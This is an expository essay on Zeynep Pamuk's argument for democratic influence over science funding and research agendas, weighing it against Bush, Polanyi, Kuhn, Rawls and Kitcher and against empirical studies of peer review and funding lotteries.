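# Zeynep Pamuk on democratic control of research agendas and science funding

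## The postwar case for letting scientists decide, and Pamuk's objections

Zeynep Pamuk is a political theorist at the University of Oxford who studies the place of science in a democracy. Governments spend large sums on scientific research, and Pamuk asks who should decide what that research investigates and what justifies giving them the choice. In the United States after the Second World War, the prevailing view was that scientists should decide. Pamuk agrees that scientists are generally better placed than anyone else to judge the quality of a proposal, but she holds that citizens have a stake in which questions researchers ask, and therefore in how funding is allocated.

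According to her profile page at Nuffield College, Oxford, Zeynep Pamuk received her doctorate from Harvard in 2017 and taught at the University of California, San Diego, and the London School of Economics before her present post. Her first book, *Politics and Expertise* (2021), covers science from research funding to its use in political decisions. It won a first-book award from the American Political Science Association's section on political theory.

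Dividing public research money involves two kinds of decision. Priority setting divides it between broad fields, such as medicine and space. Allocation within a field then divides that field's share between particular approaches and projects. Pamuk (2018) points out in *Justifying Public Funding for Science* that national political priorities already shape the division between fields in the United States. Within a field, scientists make most of the decisions through peer review, in which other scientists who work on similar things judge proposals.

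The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds research across the sciences, settled on its typical procedure for awarding grants in the early 1950s. Mazuzan, the agency's own historian, describes the procedure in *The National Science Foundation*. A researcher wrote a proposal describing the planned study, methods, available equipment, people and budget, which the researcher's university approved and signed. A programme officer at the agency read it and asked outside scientists for their opinions, which they gave by post or in a panel meeting. The officer then chose which proposals to fund, mainly on scientific merit, and always had more good ones than the money could cover. The grant formally went to the university, to support that one researcher's work.

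### Bush's promise and Kilgore's alternative

Vannevar Bush, an electrical engineer who ran the US government's wartime research office, wrote the classic case for scientific autonomy, the freedom of scientists to choose their questions and decide among themselves who gets public money. In his report to the President, *Science—the Endless Frontier* (1945), he promised that basic research, which aims to understand something with no particular practical use in mind, would bring jobs, better health and military security.

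Bush based his argument on the war. The US Army's death rate from disease had fallen from 14.1 per thousand in the First World War to 0.6 in the Second, and he credited basic findings that scientists had accumulated in peacetime. Many of the leading radar developers had studied the atomic nucleus before the war. Bush concluded that a government cannot order the discovery it wants. Progress against heart disease or cancer, he argued, would probably come from work on unrelated subjects, and might surprise the researcher. He called basic research "scientific capital" that industry, medicine and the armed forces would later draw on. He therefore wanted the state to fund universities and research institutes but leave them in control of their staff, their methods and the scope of their work, because he believed progress came from "the free play of free intellects, working on subjects of their own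 choice".

Bush did see a role for government beyond funding research. He credited official coordination with getting penicillin to the troops in time, and he wanted active public support for neglected areas such as housing and public health. But he stressed that even in the penicillin effort, officials had not told any laboratory how to do its work.

The report was also a move in a political fight. Harley Kilgore, a New Deal senator from West Virginia, had been introducing bills for a federal science agency since 1942. The historian Kevles, in *The Crisis of Contemporary Science*, calls Kilgore's a "social welfare" approach, in which federal research would be planned around purposes such as helping small business, controlling pollution and bringing cheap electricity to the countryside. Kilgore also wanted to spread some of the money geographically and to support the social sciences, which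 Bush thought shoddy. Buckley and Ramsey (2021) want citizens on the boards of today's science agencies, and in *Undoing the Double-Cross* they stress that Kilgore's 1945 bill would have seated members of the public beside the technical experts. Bush arranged for another senator, Warren Magnuson, to introduce a rival bill on the day his report came out. According to Blevins (2020), in *NSF and postwar US science*, Kilgore felt "double-crossed" and introduced his own bill the following Monday.

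The two camps disagreed mostly about who would control the agency and what purposes it would serve. Neither wanted senators to choose experiments. Kilgore's side set out its revised bill in the Senate Committee on Military Affairs' *National Science Foundation* (1946). The President would appoint the agency's head, and at least a quarter of the funds would go to the states on an equitable geographic basis. But the same document lists the freedom of the individual scientist among its basic principles, and it leaves the choice of specific projects, except in unusual circumstances, to the agency's scientific staff.

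The hardest issue was who would control the agency. Bush wanted a part-time board, dominated by scientists, that would choose its own director. Congress passed a bill along those lines in 1947, but President Truman vetoed it, complaining that it showed "a distinct lack of faith in democratic processes". The act he signed in May 1950 let the President appoint both the director and the 24 board members. Its only provision on geography was that the agency should avoid "undue concentration" of its funds, and it covered the social sciences only under the phrase "other sciences".

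Kilgore won something on paper, but in practice the agency ran much as Bush had hoped. Blevins recounts that its first director, Alan Waterman, organised it around the belief that scientists knew best how to run research. The early grants went largely to a few strong universities. The agency was also tiny. Bush had proposed $33.5 million for the first year, but Congress gave it $3.5 million for its first real budget, while about 90 per cent of federal research and development money went through the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission.

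### Polanyi's market of ideas

Bush asserted that curiosity serves the public, but he did not explain why scientists in particular should control the grants. Pamuk finds that theory in the work of Michael Polanyi, a scientist turned philosopher who had been developing it in articles since the early 1940s. The best-known version is in *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962), which compares the organisation of science with the economics of producing material goods.

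Polanyi's argument has two premises. The first is that nobody can predict where the important discoveries will come from, so a committee that tries to steer science towards a chosen result will fail. Friedrich Hayek had made the same kind of argument against economic planning, saying that the planner can never gather the knowledge scattered among everyone else. The second premise is that science is cumulative. Polanyi compared it to a giant jigsaw puzzle in which each scientist watches the pieces that others put down, sees which gap can now be filled, and fills it. Only a few moves are open at any moment, and only people who have been following that part of the puzzle can tell which they are.

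Polanyi compared science to a market, in which scientists adjust to one another's results as sellers adjust to one another's prices, without a planner. The scientist most competent to take each step takes it, and their combined work advances "as by 'an invisible hand'" towards a result that nobody designed. Polanyi concluded that if grants follow scientific opinion about the most promising people and subjects, the distribution will automatically do the most for science as a whole.

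Polanyi's comparison with a market has a weakness that Pamuk does not press. Buyers in a market decide what is worth paying for, but in Polanyi's republic taxpayers pay and scientists decide. His argument is about what is best for the advancement of science, and it needs a further step to show what is best for the people who fund it. *The Democratization of Science*, a chapter on the subject, describes how the standard account fills that gap with a division of labour in which the public sets social ends through politics and scientists supply the facts about how to reach them.

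### Where Pamuk thinks the argument fails

Pamuk first objects to Bush's idea of the public good, which consisted of full employment, cheaper and better goods, an edge in trade, more productive farms, and cures for disease. She calls this a materialist vision that came from an elite. She thinks Bush supplied it himself because saying that citizens should work out through politics what they want from science would have invited them to direct it. He could have said instead that scientists know best what is good for the country. That would have been openly undemocratic but, in her view, more coherent, because it would have explained why scientists should be in charge.

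Bush could fairly reply that his list was uncontroversial, since few people in 1945 opposed jobs or penicillin, but citizens can agree on every item and still disagree about the order, or want something that is not on the list. The list also did not fully reflect Bush's own beliefs. In a twelve-page letter about Kilgore's 1943 bill, which Blevins quotes, he objected that the senator took too narrow a view of the purpose of science, and said that its primary aim was to increase human knowledge and understanding. The report's emphasis on material benefits looks like salesmanship, and Pamuk calls it a clever strategy.

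Pamuk also argues that Bush had no evidence that paying for curiosity-driven basic research was the best way to get the goods he described, since no country had ever done so on such a scale. *Saving Science*, an essay in the technology magazine *The New Atlantis*, calls his sentence about free intellects a "beautiful lie". Pamuk makes the milder charge that the claim was bold and untested.

The postwar record is good. Kevles lists silicon chips, cancer chemotherapies, communications satellites and more than three dozen Nobel Prizes from the quarter-century after the war. He judges that the system worked "pretty much as Bush had proposed", since even the Defense Department listened to what leading academics thought worth studying. This record is strong evidence for funding science generously, but it is much harder to tell how much of the success came from letting scientists divide the money.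 Funding was abundant and mostly military, and there is no way to compare the results with what the same spending would have achieved under Kilgore's rules.

Pamuk accepts Polanyi's first premise, that breakthroughs are unpredictable, but denies that it justifies scientific autonomy. If nobody can tell where the next breakthrough will come from, scientists can't either, and a government might as well fund every project equally or choose by lottery. The economist Toivanen (2026), in *Public Funding of Universities*, gives unpredictability as a reason for base funding with almost no conditions, alongside competitive grants. A defender of peer review can rightly answer that some proposals are plainly incompetent even if nobody can foresee which of the competent ones will matter. This justifies letting experts screen out bad proposals, but ranking the rest requires insiders to see which move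 comes next, and Polanyi needs his jigsaw analogy to support that claim.

Pamuk brings in Thomas Kuhn, whose *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* appeared in 1962, the same year as Polanyi's essay. Kuhn agreed that scientists spend most of their time on small, esoteric puzzles, but he denied that the solutions gradually add up to one picture of the truth. In his account, scientists work within a paradigm, a shared set of methods, standards and accepted results, and a puzzle matters only in relation to it. Over time they run into anomalies, results that the paradigm cannot explain. If enough of these accumulate, the paradigm breaks down and another replaces it in what Kuhn called a scientific revolution. The largest discoveries come from these revolutions, which scientists working in the old paradigm neither intend nor welcome.

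If Kuhn is right, expertise in today's puzzles is no guide to where the biggest discoveries lie. Kuhn still wanted scientists left alone, because only someone steeped in a paradigm will notice when something does not fit. Pamuk thinks he assumed that challengers would keep appearing. By his own account, scientists do everything they can to protect their paradigm, so they may well succeed. She argues that his heroes (Copernicus, Newton, Lavoisier, Einstein) worked before there was a professional community with the institutional tools to keep new ideas out. Now most research depends on grants, and the easiest way to defend a paradigm is to fund the projects that develop it and turn down those that attack it. Extending Polanyi's comparison, she warns of monopolies in knowledge and says that science needs an equivalent of antitrust law.

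This is the most original of her objections and also the most open to challenge, since it describes what a closed community could do. One difficulty is that American science funding is spread across several agencies. A physicist whom the NSF turned down in the 1950s might still try the Navy or the Atomic Energy Commission. One school of thought could have captured Bush's single agency more easily than the mix of agencies Congress produced. But agencies that consult the same experts may well reach the same verdict, and researchers can measure whether those experts mark down new ideas.

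### Does peer review penalise new ideas?

Pamuk cites a short commentary by Nicholson and Ioannidis (2012), *Research Grants: Conform and Be Funded*, as evidence that the danger is real. They reported that about three in five US-based scientists who were lead authors on extremely highly cited life-science papers were not principal investigators on a current grant from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The figure is striking but hard to interpret, because some of those scientists may never have applied, and a paper with a thousand citations can be influential without challenging accepted views.

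In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and colleagues (2016) ran a real grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned proposals to evaluators, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Highly novel proposals got lower scores, which supports Pamuk's worry about the outcome. The results fit her explanation less well, because evaluators were also harsher on proposals close to their own expertise, and people guarding a paradigm ought to favor work that resembles theirs. The evaluators seem instead to have found more fault in work they knew more about, and to have distrusted unfamiliar work. The experiment also does not show whether the novel proposals deserved higher scores.

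Results from journals point the other way. Teplitskiy, Peng, Blasco and colleagues (2022), in *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, examined more than 20,000 manuscripts submitted to two leading biology journals and several thousand more sent to physics journals. They measured novelty by how unusual the combinations of sources in a manuscript's reference list were. Manuscripts in the most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those in the least novel fifth. However, journal referees see finished results, while grant panels must judge work that nobody has done yet, and reviewers are probably more willing to accept a novel approach once it has succeeded.

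The best defence of grant review is that its scores help predict how funded research turns out. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Li and Agha followed more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Among these grants, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 19 per cent fewer high-impact publications, even after controlling for the applicant's track record and institution. So reviewers can tell better proposals from worse ones to a useful degree, which counts against replacing them entirely with equal shares or a lottery. But Li and Agha could not follow the proposals that panels rejected, which would include the challengers Pamuk thinks are missing, and citations measure esteem within the same community whose judgement is in question.

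The White House now complains about conformity too. *A New Golden Age* (2026), its report modelled on Bush's, says that review panels "often gatekeep proposals by consensus" and so discourage transformative ideas. As an official diagnosis, this deserves less weight than the studies.

This evidence suggests that grant reviewers are competent and somewhat cautious, which is a lesser fault than the suppression Pamuk fears. Her objection can still hold, because a slight bias against unfamiliar work, repeated across many panels, could leave a field with fewer rival approaches. Pamuk does not propose abolishing peer review to correct this. She grants that a scientific community able to enforce its own standards produces more reliable knowledge, and that politicians who meddle with grants may be short-sighted or may want to hide an inconvenient finding. Her remedies, such as reserving money for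 unconventional approaches, leave most judgements of quality to scientists.

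## Pamuk's argument that funding science is a political power

Even if Bush and Polanyi were wrong about who should control the money, that doesn't explain why taxpayers should fund science at all. Pamuk thinks the reason for funding it also affects how much say the public should have. Before giving her own answer, she considers one from John Rawls, the American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped liberal thinking about what a state may demand of its citizens.

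### Rawls, opera and the shrimp on a treadmill

Rawls wrote only a few passages about science, and he always paired it with the arts. He distinguished spending that justice requires, such as the cost of property law and a fair tax system, from spending on discretionary goods, which include science and opera. Citizens must pay for what justice requires whatever the majority wants, but the state may provide discretionary goods only if enough citizens want them. He thought that taxing everyone for opera, on the grounds that it is intrinsically valuable, would make some people pay for other people's idea of a good life. He therefore wanted people to pay for discretionary goods in proportion to the benefit they received.

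To put this into practice, Rawls borrowed a rule from the economist Knut Wicksell. Anyone who proposes a public good must also propose a way of sharing its cost, and the package passes only if everybody approves it. Suppose a telescope costs $90 and three citizens value it at $60, $40 and nothing. Taxes of $54, $36 and nothing leave nobody worse off, so all three can agree. But each person's tax depends on how much they say the telescope is worth to them, so everyone has a reason to understate its value. If the second citizen says $30, she pays $30 and saves $6. If the first citizen also understates, the stated values no longer cover the cost, and the group goes without a telescope worth $100 to its members. Pamuk adds that even if citizens were honest, the state could do very little under this rule, since it forbids any spending that makes even one person worse off.

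The British political theorist Brian Barry wanted citizens to settle such questions like other political disagreements, by arguing and then voting under a fair procedure such as majority rule. Some citizens will help pay for things they do not want, such as a football stadium or an opera house, but they accept this because they expect to win other votes. Pamuk notes that this is a poor bargain for a minority that always loses. Rawls came to a similar view in his later books, which allow voters to spend large sums on art and science once they have met the demands of justice.

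On this later view, Bush's promises of jobs and cures are legitimate arguments, but they have to compete for votes with arguments for funding more applied research, or no research at all. American conservatives have often argued for less funding. In 2011 Fox News mocked the NSF for funding a study that put shrimp on a treadmill, and in 2013 it attacked a publicly funded Yale study of duck genitalia. The duck researcher replied that basic research is worth funding as a whole because nobody can predict which odd projects will prove useful. The shrimp researcher replied that the health of marine animals affects the safety of seafood.

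Both replies appeal to benefits, so neither can answer a taxpayer who does not want the benefits or thinks they cost too much. Defending the system as a whole also does little to justify a single project expensive enough to attract attention, such as the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator that the US government abandoned in the 1990s. Pamuk does not see this as a fault in the liberal view, because it may be right for scientists' autonomy to end where they cannot persuade the public that a costly project is worth the money.

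She argues that Rawls's framework misses a different kind of attack. In 2017 the Trump administration proposed large cuts to climate research on the grounds that it clashed with the country's energy needs and economic strength. Unlike critics of the shrimp study, who thought its findings were worthless, critics of climate research feared that its findings would do harm by changing energy policy, a fear that opera does not raise.

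### Three political roles for science

Pamuk bases her own justification on the fact that officials and citizens in modern secular states accept science as the authority on what is true. Even people who reject a scientific claim usually call it mistaken or unscientific. She adds that this authority comes from public acceptance, since astrologers also claim to reveal the truth but, she hopes, have no influence on policy.

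Because of this authority, governments need science to make policies that work. They cannot decide what to do about smoking or vaccines on values alone. Dictatorships have the same need, so this reason for funding science is not specific to democracies. It still takes some research out of Rawls's discretionary group, because a duty to do something includes a duty to provide the means. If a state owes care to people with a rare disease, it may also owe them research into a cure. Pamuk admits that it will often be unclear whether a particular project would help.

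Another reason for democracies to fund science is that it gives citizens knowledge that does not come from the government. Officials often defend their decisions by citing experts, and citizens can challenge them only if they can draw on expertise too. In her 2026 essay *How to Save Science*, Pamuk calls science "the precondition of democratic government in modern societies". She complains that defenders of research who talk only about growth and medicine overlook this, while the Trump administration seems to understand it. But the government pays for much of this supposedly independent knowledge, which can be independent only if officials cannot withhold money from researchers whose findings embarrass them.

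Science also sets the political agenda. When scientists choose what to study, they influence which problems the public notices and which solutions are available to politicians. Pamuk quotes the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider: "The definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power." People who distribute research money hold some of this power, whether or not they mean to use it.

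Her main example is climate change, for which she draws on the science-policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz. Early climate researchers concentrated on the causes and effects of warming because they assumed that solutions would follow once they understood the physics. For many years, funding for research on adaptation and new technology lagged. The physical research put climate change on the agenda for good, but governments had fewer ways to deal with it than they might have had. In a 2021 Democracy Paradox podcast interview, *Zeynep Pamuk on the Role of Science and Expertise in a Democracy*, she adds that many models focused on global temperature and neglected local effects, so American states and African countries had little to guide their own plans.

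Her second example in the interview is genetically modified crops. Laboratory studies repeatedly showed that the crops do not harm human cells, but many opponents were worried about ecosystems, local seeds and farmers who might come to depend on seed companies. Few researchers studied those questions, because the work was slow and expensive, the companies had little reason to pay for it and regulators did not demand it. The opponents looked unscientific partly because nobody had funded the science that would have tested their claims.

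These cases show that early research choices limit later political ones, but it is less clear that public control would have produced better choices. Climate scientists had a good reason to start with causes, since governments were unlikely to prepare for a change they did not believe in. Voters who had barely heard of global warming would probably not have demanded research on adapting to it. For modified crops, companies and regulators seem to have caused the gap at least as much as scientists did. Pamuk's more modest point is that there was little public discussion of what people wanted climate science to do.

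*The Democratization of Science* extends the argument. People can try to avoid a risk only if they know about it, and they pursue only goals they think are possible, so research affects what the public wants as well as how it can get it. This undermines the division of labour in which voters choose the ends and scientists find the means.

### Where the public should have a say

The three roles have conflicting implications for who should control funding. If research sets the agenda, citizens should be able to influence it. But effective policy and accountability both depend on reliable knowledge, which political interference in grants can damage. Pamuk therefore accepts a presumption in favour of scientific autonomy. She thinks other considerations can outweigh it, including the danger that scientists will use their control of grants to shut out challenges to their paradigm.

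She wants public influence to be greatest in setting priorities. In her view, dividing money between biomedical research and environmental studies, or between space and ocean research, is like dividing a budget between schools and hospitals. Experts can advise on where progress is likely, but the ranking of priorities should follow citizens' values.

Pamuk thinks that leaving each field's money to its scientists, as many people would, gives up too much democratic control, because allocation within a field determines which answers to a problem will exist. When a policy question reaches the public, laypeople can accept or reject the scientific options in front of them, but "they cannot produce new science". *The Democratization of Science* uses cancer as an example. Researchers can concentrate on preventing the disease or on treating it, and those who study its causes can look at personal habits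 or at pollution and social conditions. Voters who support cancer research have not chosen between these approaches, although the choice will shape the health policies open to them.

Pamuk does not want citizens or bureaucrats to decide on individual grants. But these decisions are hard to separate from broader funding priorities, because one very large project can absorb much of a field's budget, as the Super Collider threatened to do. In her 2018 article, she suggests reserving seats for non-experts on funding committees, but in the Democracy Paradox interview she says she is not suggesting that citizens sit on them. The two statements are compatible if non-experts help choose a programme's direction and scientists score the proposals, but she does not say this explicitly.

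### Reserved money, outsiders and lotteries

Most of the remedies in Pamuk's 2018 article aim to stop any one school of thought from controlling a field. Funders could set money aside for unconventional approaches, less established scientists and risky long-term work, so that these would not have to compete with mainstream proposals. They could also appoint scientists with differing views and experts from other disciplines to their committees. Outsiders have less reason to defend a field's paradigm, but including them may not be enough if reviewers simply distrust unfamiliar work, as an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues suggested.

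She also suggests distributing some of the money by lottery. Reviewers would remove proposals below a quality threshold, and a random draw would choose among the rest. This would stop reviewers from favouring their own school of thought among the proposals that passed, but they might still judge a very unorthodox proposal incompetent and exclude it from the draw. A lower threshold would let in more unorthodox proposals, but also more bad work.

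If review scores are as informative as Li and Agha's study suggests, a lottery among all acceptable proposals would also probably pass over some of the best, because it ignores differences in their scores. The case for a lottery is strongest among proposals that reviewers cannot tell apart. Bedessem's *Should we fund research randomly?* criticises the more radical view that funders should distribute most public money for basic science at random, whereas Pamuk asks only that they distribute "at least some portion" this way.

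Some funders have begun testing lotteries. A trial can show fairly quickly whether a lottery saves reviewers time and whether applicants accept the result. To learn whether it also produces more original science, researchers would have to randomly assign similar proposals to a lottery or a panel and follow the winners for years. Even a successful lottery would not give citizens more control, because it takes power from reviewers without giving it to anyone else. It may eventually benefit democracy, but only indirectly, by giving voters a wider range of ideas to choose from.

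Pamuk's 2022 article *Politics and expertise* summarises the three funding proposals in her book. The first is to let the public help set priorities and to direct more money to needs that science has neglected. She also wants funders to check afterwards whether the research achieved what the public wanted. In the Democracy Paradox interview, she says she was puzzled to find no large-scale accounting of what public research money achieves. The second proposal is to fund a wider range of approaches, partly through lotteries, because she doubts that either majority voting or peer review protects dissent well enough.

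The third is a democratic right to withdraw funding from some research whose risks are high and very uncertain. Societies already restrict experiments that might hurt their participants, and Pamuk finds it arbitrary to ignore harm to everyone else. One of her examples is gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more deadly or contagious to prepare for pandemics. In *Siyaset ve Uzmanlık*, the Turkish edition of her book, Pamuk (2023) explains how the risk to outsiders can be overlooked. Funders judge a proposal's scientific merit, ethics boards consider only its human subjects, and officials set safety requirements after the funding is approved.

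The Obama administration paused this research in 2014, and the US government lifted the pause in 2017. In Undark's interview *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, Pamuk says it is very hard to find any record of the reasoning. She wants such decisions to combine expert assessments of risk with the public's attitude towards that risk. This argument is simpler than the one about agenda setting, because people who might die in a laboratory accident have a claim to be heard whether or not their taxes paid for the experiment.

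### Do political effects give the public a right to decide?

Pamuk needs to show more than that research decisions have political effects. Newspaper editors also influence which problems the public notices, but few people want voters to edit the newspapers. Her case is stronger than this comparison suggests, because readers can switch papers, while taxpayers cannot withdraw their share of the research budget or escape the policies based on the research. This gives the public a claim to authority over the funding system, though it may still be wise to let scientists make most of the decisions.

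Bagenstos (2026) makes a version of this point in *The unitary executive assault*, a response to her essay. Bagenstos, a law professor who served as a senior government lawyer under President Biden, agrees that science funding is political and that deferring too much to scientists can entrench their orthodoxies. But he argues that Congress may decide that delegating authority to scientists is the best way to get the results it wants, and that it exercises democratic power when it requires the NIH and the NSF to use peer review. *The Democratization of Science* likewise treats delegation as democratic, provided that the public chooses what to delegate and keeps control over its agents.

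Pamuk's 2018 article contains a partial answer. Scientists' earlier funding choices limit the options open to elected politicians, even when the politicians keep the formal power to decide. Congress can spot an overspent programme much more easily than research that nobody funded. Delegation therefore needs a safeguard beyond ordinary oversight, such as guaranteed funding for rival approaches. Bagenstos could accept this, since he wants any delegation to be provisional and supports both congressional oversight and Pamuk's suggestion of citizen oversight juries. Pamuk herself concludes that citizens and policymakers should be responsible for designing the funding system, which leaves plenty of room for peer review.

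A recent proposal from the White House budget office shows why it matters who acts for the public. According to Science Friday's *Under proposed rule, science funding must pass political review* (2026), officials would check whether individual grant proposals fitted the administration's priorities, regardless of scientific merit. The political effects of funding do not by themselves justify this kind of control. Pamuk rejects the proposal because it would replace the unaccountable judgement of scientists with the unaccountable judgement of presidential appointees. Bagenstos adds that the administration has refused to fund research on subjects such as vaccine hesitancy even when Congress had required it.

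*The Wrong Gatekeeper*, an essay from the science-policy centre CSPO, proposes a clearer division of roles, in which scientists judge merit, Congress defines public purposes and the public helps deliberate on contested values. This works well for setting priorities and for judging single grants. It is less helpful for allocating funds within a field, where choosing between research on the causes of climate change and research on adaptation requires judgements about both science and public purposes.

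Others doubt that the public would choose well. The Democracy Paradox interviewer asked Pamuk whether citizens might have dismissed the research behind the mRNA vaccines as a waste of money. She replied that scientists may also spend public money on things nobody will need, and gave the Super Collider as an example. Her answer shows that scientists are fallible, but it gives no reason to think that citizens would do better. It also brings back the problem that research is unpredictable, which she accepted when she criticised Polanyi. If nobody can foresee which project will matter, voters cannot steer science towards a particular discovery. They can more reasonably ask for work on a neglected question, such as how a region might cope with drought, and her argument is most persuasive for requests of that kind.

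Matthew Benjamin Cole, who reviewed her book in 2023, objects that she treats the public as a single agent with one set of wishes. She criticises pandemic models for neglecting racial and class disparities, but democratic processes often neglect the same people, and he finds no principles in the book to stop the rich and well educated from dominating public consultations. He also finds it odd that she says so little about the role of industry when arguing for public funding. In her 2018 article, she suggests that public money might have to counterbalance private research, but that does not answer his point about inequality. That point raises Barry's problem of the permanent minority again, because people with a rare disease could lose every vote on research priorities.

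Szafrański, another reviewer, thinks Pamuk's search for a balance between science and democracy turns political conflicts into managerial ones. This objection is stronger against institutions that must answer yes or no, such as the science court she proposes for disputes over expert advice, than against her funding proposals. A research budget can support rival approaches, so the losing side in a dispute can still get some money to test its ideas.

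## Who should speak for the public: Kitcher's ideal deliberators, elected officials or citizen juries

If citizens disagree about what they want from science, as Cole points out, somebody has to work out what "the public" wants. The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks voting, the obvious method, is a bad one. In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), he argues that research should instead pursue the questions citizens would choose if they understood the science and had listened to one another, an ideal he calls well-ordered science.

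### Well-ordered science

Kitcher calls majority rule by uninformed voters "vulgar democracy". He expects such voters to dismiss questions whose importance takes some knowledge to see, prefer quick benefits and pour money into a few fashionable topics. He compares his alternative to a family deciding how to spend a free evening. Its members explain what they would like and how strongly they feel, learn more about the options and settle on something nobody hates. It may not be what any of them would have voted for at the start.

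Kitcher imagines deliberators who represent the range of views in a society deciding what they want from research. They first learn what each line of research might yield, including answers to questions people are curious about, and revise their wishes accordingly. Kitcher calls the result tutored preferences. They then explain these preferences to one another, revise them again and try to agree on a weighted list of the outcomes they want. They vote only if they cannot agree.

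Experts with no personal stake then estimate each project's chance of delivering those outcomes. An arbitrator combines the weights and the chances to find the best set of projects for each possible budget, leaving out projects that break moral limits the deliberators have set. The deliberators then choose the budget, and with it the research agenda.

Suppose three projects cost $10 million each, and the deliberators score the value of each one's success in points. A project's expected value is that score multiplied by its chance of success.

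| Project | Value before deliberation | Value after deliberation | Chance of success | Expected value before | Expected value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart drug | 100 | 100 | 20% | 20 | 20 |
| Drought-resistant crop | 15 | 60 | 50% | 7.5 | 30 |
| Survey of early galaxies | 10 | 30 | 90% | 9 | 27 |

Most of these citizens live in cities and at first care little about the crop. Then farmers explain that another drought would ruin them, and astronomers explain what the survey could reveal. Before deliberating, the group would have spent a $10 million budget on the heart drug, but now it chooses the crop. With $20 million, it funds the crop and the survey but not the heart drug.

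Every number in this calculation depends on someone's judgement. If other cardiologists put the heart drug's chance of success at 35 per cent, its expected value rises to 35 and it comes first. Kitcher would have the arbitrator follow the majority of the people whom informed deliberators most often regard as experts. In practice these would often be a field's established scientists, who Pamuk fears will protect their paradigm. And if breakthroughs are as unpredictable as she and Polanyi think, an honest estimate may be too vague to help. Kitcher allows experts to give a range, but a range of 5 to 50 per cent could put the drug either first or last.

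The values are just as uncertain, since a more eloquent farmer might have won the crop 80 points. Kitcher also acknowledges the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always satisfy a few conditions that seem reasonable. Kitcher accepts that his procedure may therefore give strange results in some cases, and hopes those cases are far-fetched.

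Moral limits can change the ranking too. If the heart drug required experiments on embryos, the majority might allow them over a minority's objections. Kitcher suggests that the deliberators could still give the drug a lower value out of respect for the minority, or pay extra for a method that everyone accepts.

Funding the most promising projects can also be a mistake when two of them tackle the same problem. Kitcher imagines chemists who can look for a molecule's structure by a reliable method or a risky one. Suppose half of them would have a 60 per cent chance of success with the reliable method, and adding the other half would raise this only to 65 per cent. If the second half instead try the risky method, with a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one method works is 68 per cent, provided the two succeed or fail independently. A well-ordered agenda would therefore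 sometimes support an approach that will probably fail, which adds to Pamuk's case for funding rival approaches.

For Kitcher, science is well ordered if it follows the agenda that ideal deliberators would choose, even if no such deliberation takes place. He thinks a real nationwide discussion would probably be an extraordinarily bad idea, because it would be expensive and real people do not deliberate like ideal ones. In principle, a committee of scientists could meet his standard without consulting anyone else.

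Kitcher revised the theory in *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011). In the 2001 book, the deliberators represented only the society that paid for the research, although they had to learn about the needs of people elsewhere. The later book imagines a conversation "embodying all human points of view, under conditions of mutual engagement". Brown notes in a review of the later book that the public's moral and political values also help determine which problems count as significant, whereas in 2001 scientists could judge significance before those values came in.

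### Getting the right agenda and having a say

Pamuk's 2018 article cites Kitcher three times but never discusses well-ordered science or compares her view with his. The second chapter of her book is titled "Significant Knowledge", which recalls Kitcher's view that science should seek significant truths. Readers can infer from their writings where the two agree and differ.

Pamuk and Kitcher agree that early research choices can restrict later ones. Kitcher's example, which he admits is controversial, is the contraceptive pill. Suppose that before the research began, each sex would have preferred a pill for the other, and that funders followed the men's preference. The female pill would then have had a head start, and a male pill would have cost more or had worse side effects. Women might keep choosing the female pill even though they never got the choice they wanted. Pamuk describes the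 same pattern in climate research.

Kitcher and Pamuk seem to differ over whether the right outcome is enough. In the Democracy Paradox interview, Pamuk says that science gets its authority from truth and democracy from agreement between citizens. On that view, it matters whether citizens actually agreed to an agenda, not only whether they would have. If a committee that nobody can dismiss happened to choose the crop and the galaxy survey, its choice would meet Kitcher's standard, but Pamuk would presumably still object that the committee answers to no one.

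Brown similarly criticizes Kitcher for seeming happy to let an elite decide as long as its decisions come close to the ideal result. Brown thinks John Dewey, the philosopher whose account of democracy Kitcher says he follows, would have preferred real participation even if the results were further from the ideal. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, goes further and argues that there is no reason to adopt the ideal at all.

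The ideal also has a practical weakness, because anyone in power can claim to know what ideal deliberators would choose and nobody can check. The ideal is more useful for finding faults in an existing agenda, which people can do without knowing what the ideal agenda would be. Kitcher notes that one reason for mapping the human genome was to prevent the births of children with devastating genetic diseases. Meanwhile, about a million American children were living in apartments with toxic levels of lead. Anyone who supported the genome project because it would spare children from suffering had the same reason to support removing the lead.

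### How real citizens might take part

Sceptics of public participation say teaching citizens enough science would either take far too long or change too few minds to improve on an ordinary vote. In 2001 Kitcher said the evidence to answer them was not available, and that nobody should rule the idea out before trying it, perhaps on a small scale. A reviewer of his book in The Nation complained that he had little to say about past attempts to direct science.

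Cole notes that Pamuk wants the public to have more power because she thinks democracy requires it, and that she does not argue that the public is especially wise. Evidence of public ignorance therefore weakens her case less, though it still matters. If citizens' choices kept leaving them with fewer cures and worse policies, they would have good reason to hand the decisions back to scientists.

Lack of expertise matters least when people are choosing between goals. A patient who cannot judge the design of a clinical trial can still say whether she would rather have less pain or a longer life. According to *The Democratization of Science*, advocates of public participation want a say in how science is produced, shared and applied, not a vote on whether hypotheses are true, as critics sometimes mockingly suggest.

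Medicine provides some evidence that patients can set useful priorities. In Britain, the James Lind Alliance brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on which questions about a disease they most want researchers to answer. Crowe and colleagues (2015), in *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research*, compared these priorities with registered trials. Drugs made up fewer than a fifth of the treatments in the priorities, but more than a third in non-commercial trials and more than four-fifths in commercial ones. So patients and clinicians can produce a list that differs from what researchers are studying, but the comparison cannot show that following it would improve anyone's health.

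A much larger exercise took place in the Netherlands in 2015, when the organisers of a National Research Agenda invited anyone to submit questions. They received about 11,700, which experts grouped into 140 broader ones. With an average of more than 80 submissions for each final question, the experts had a great deal of influence over the result.

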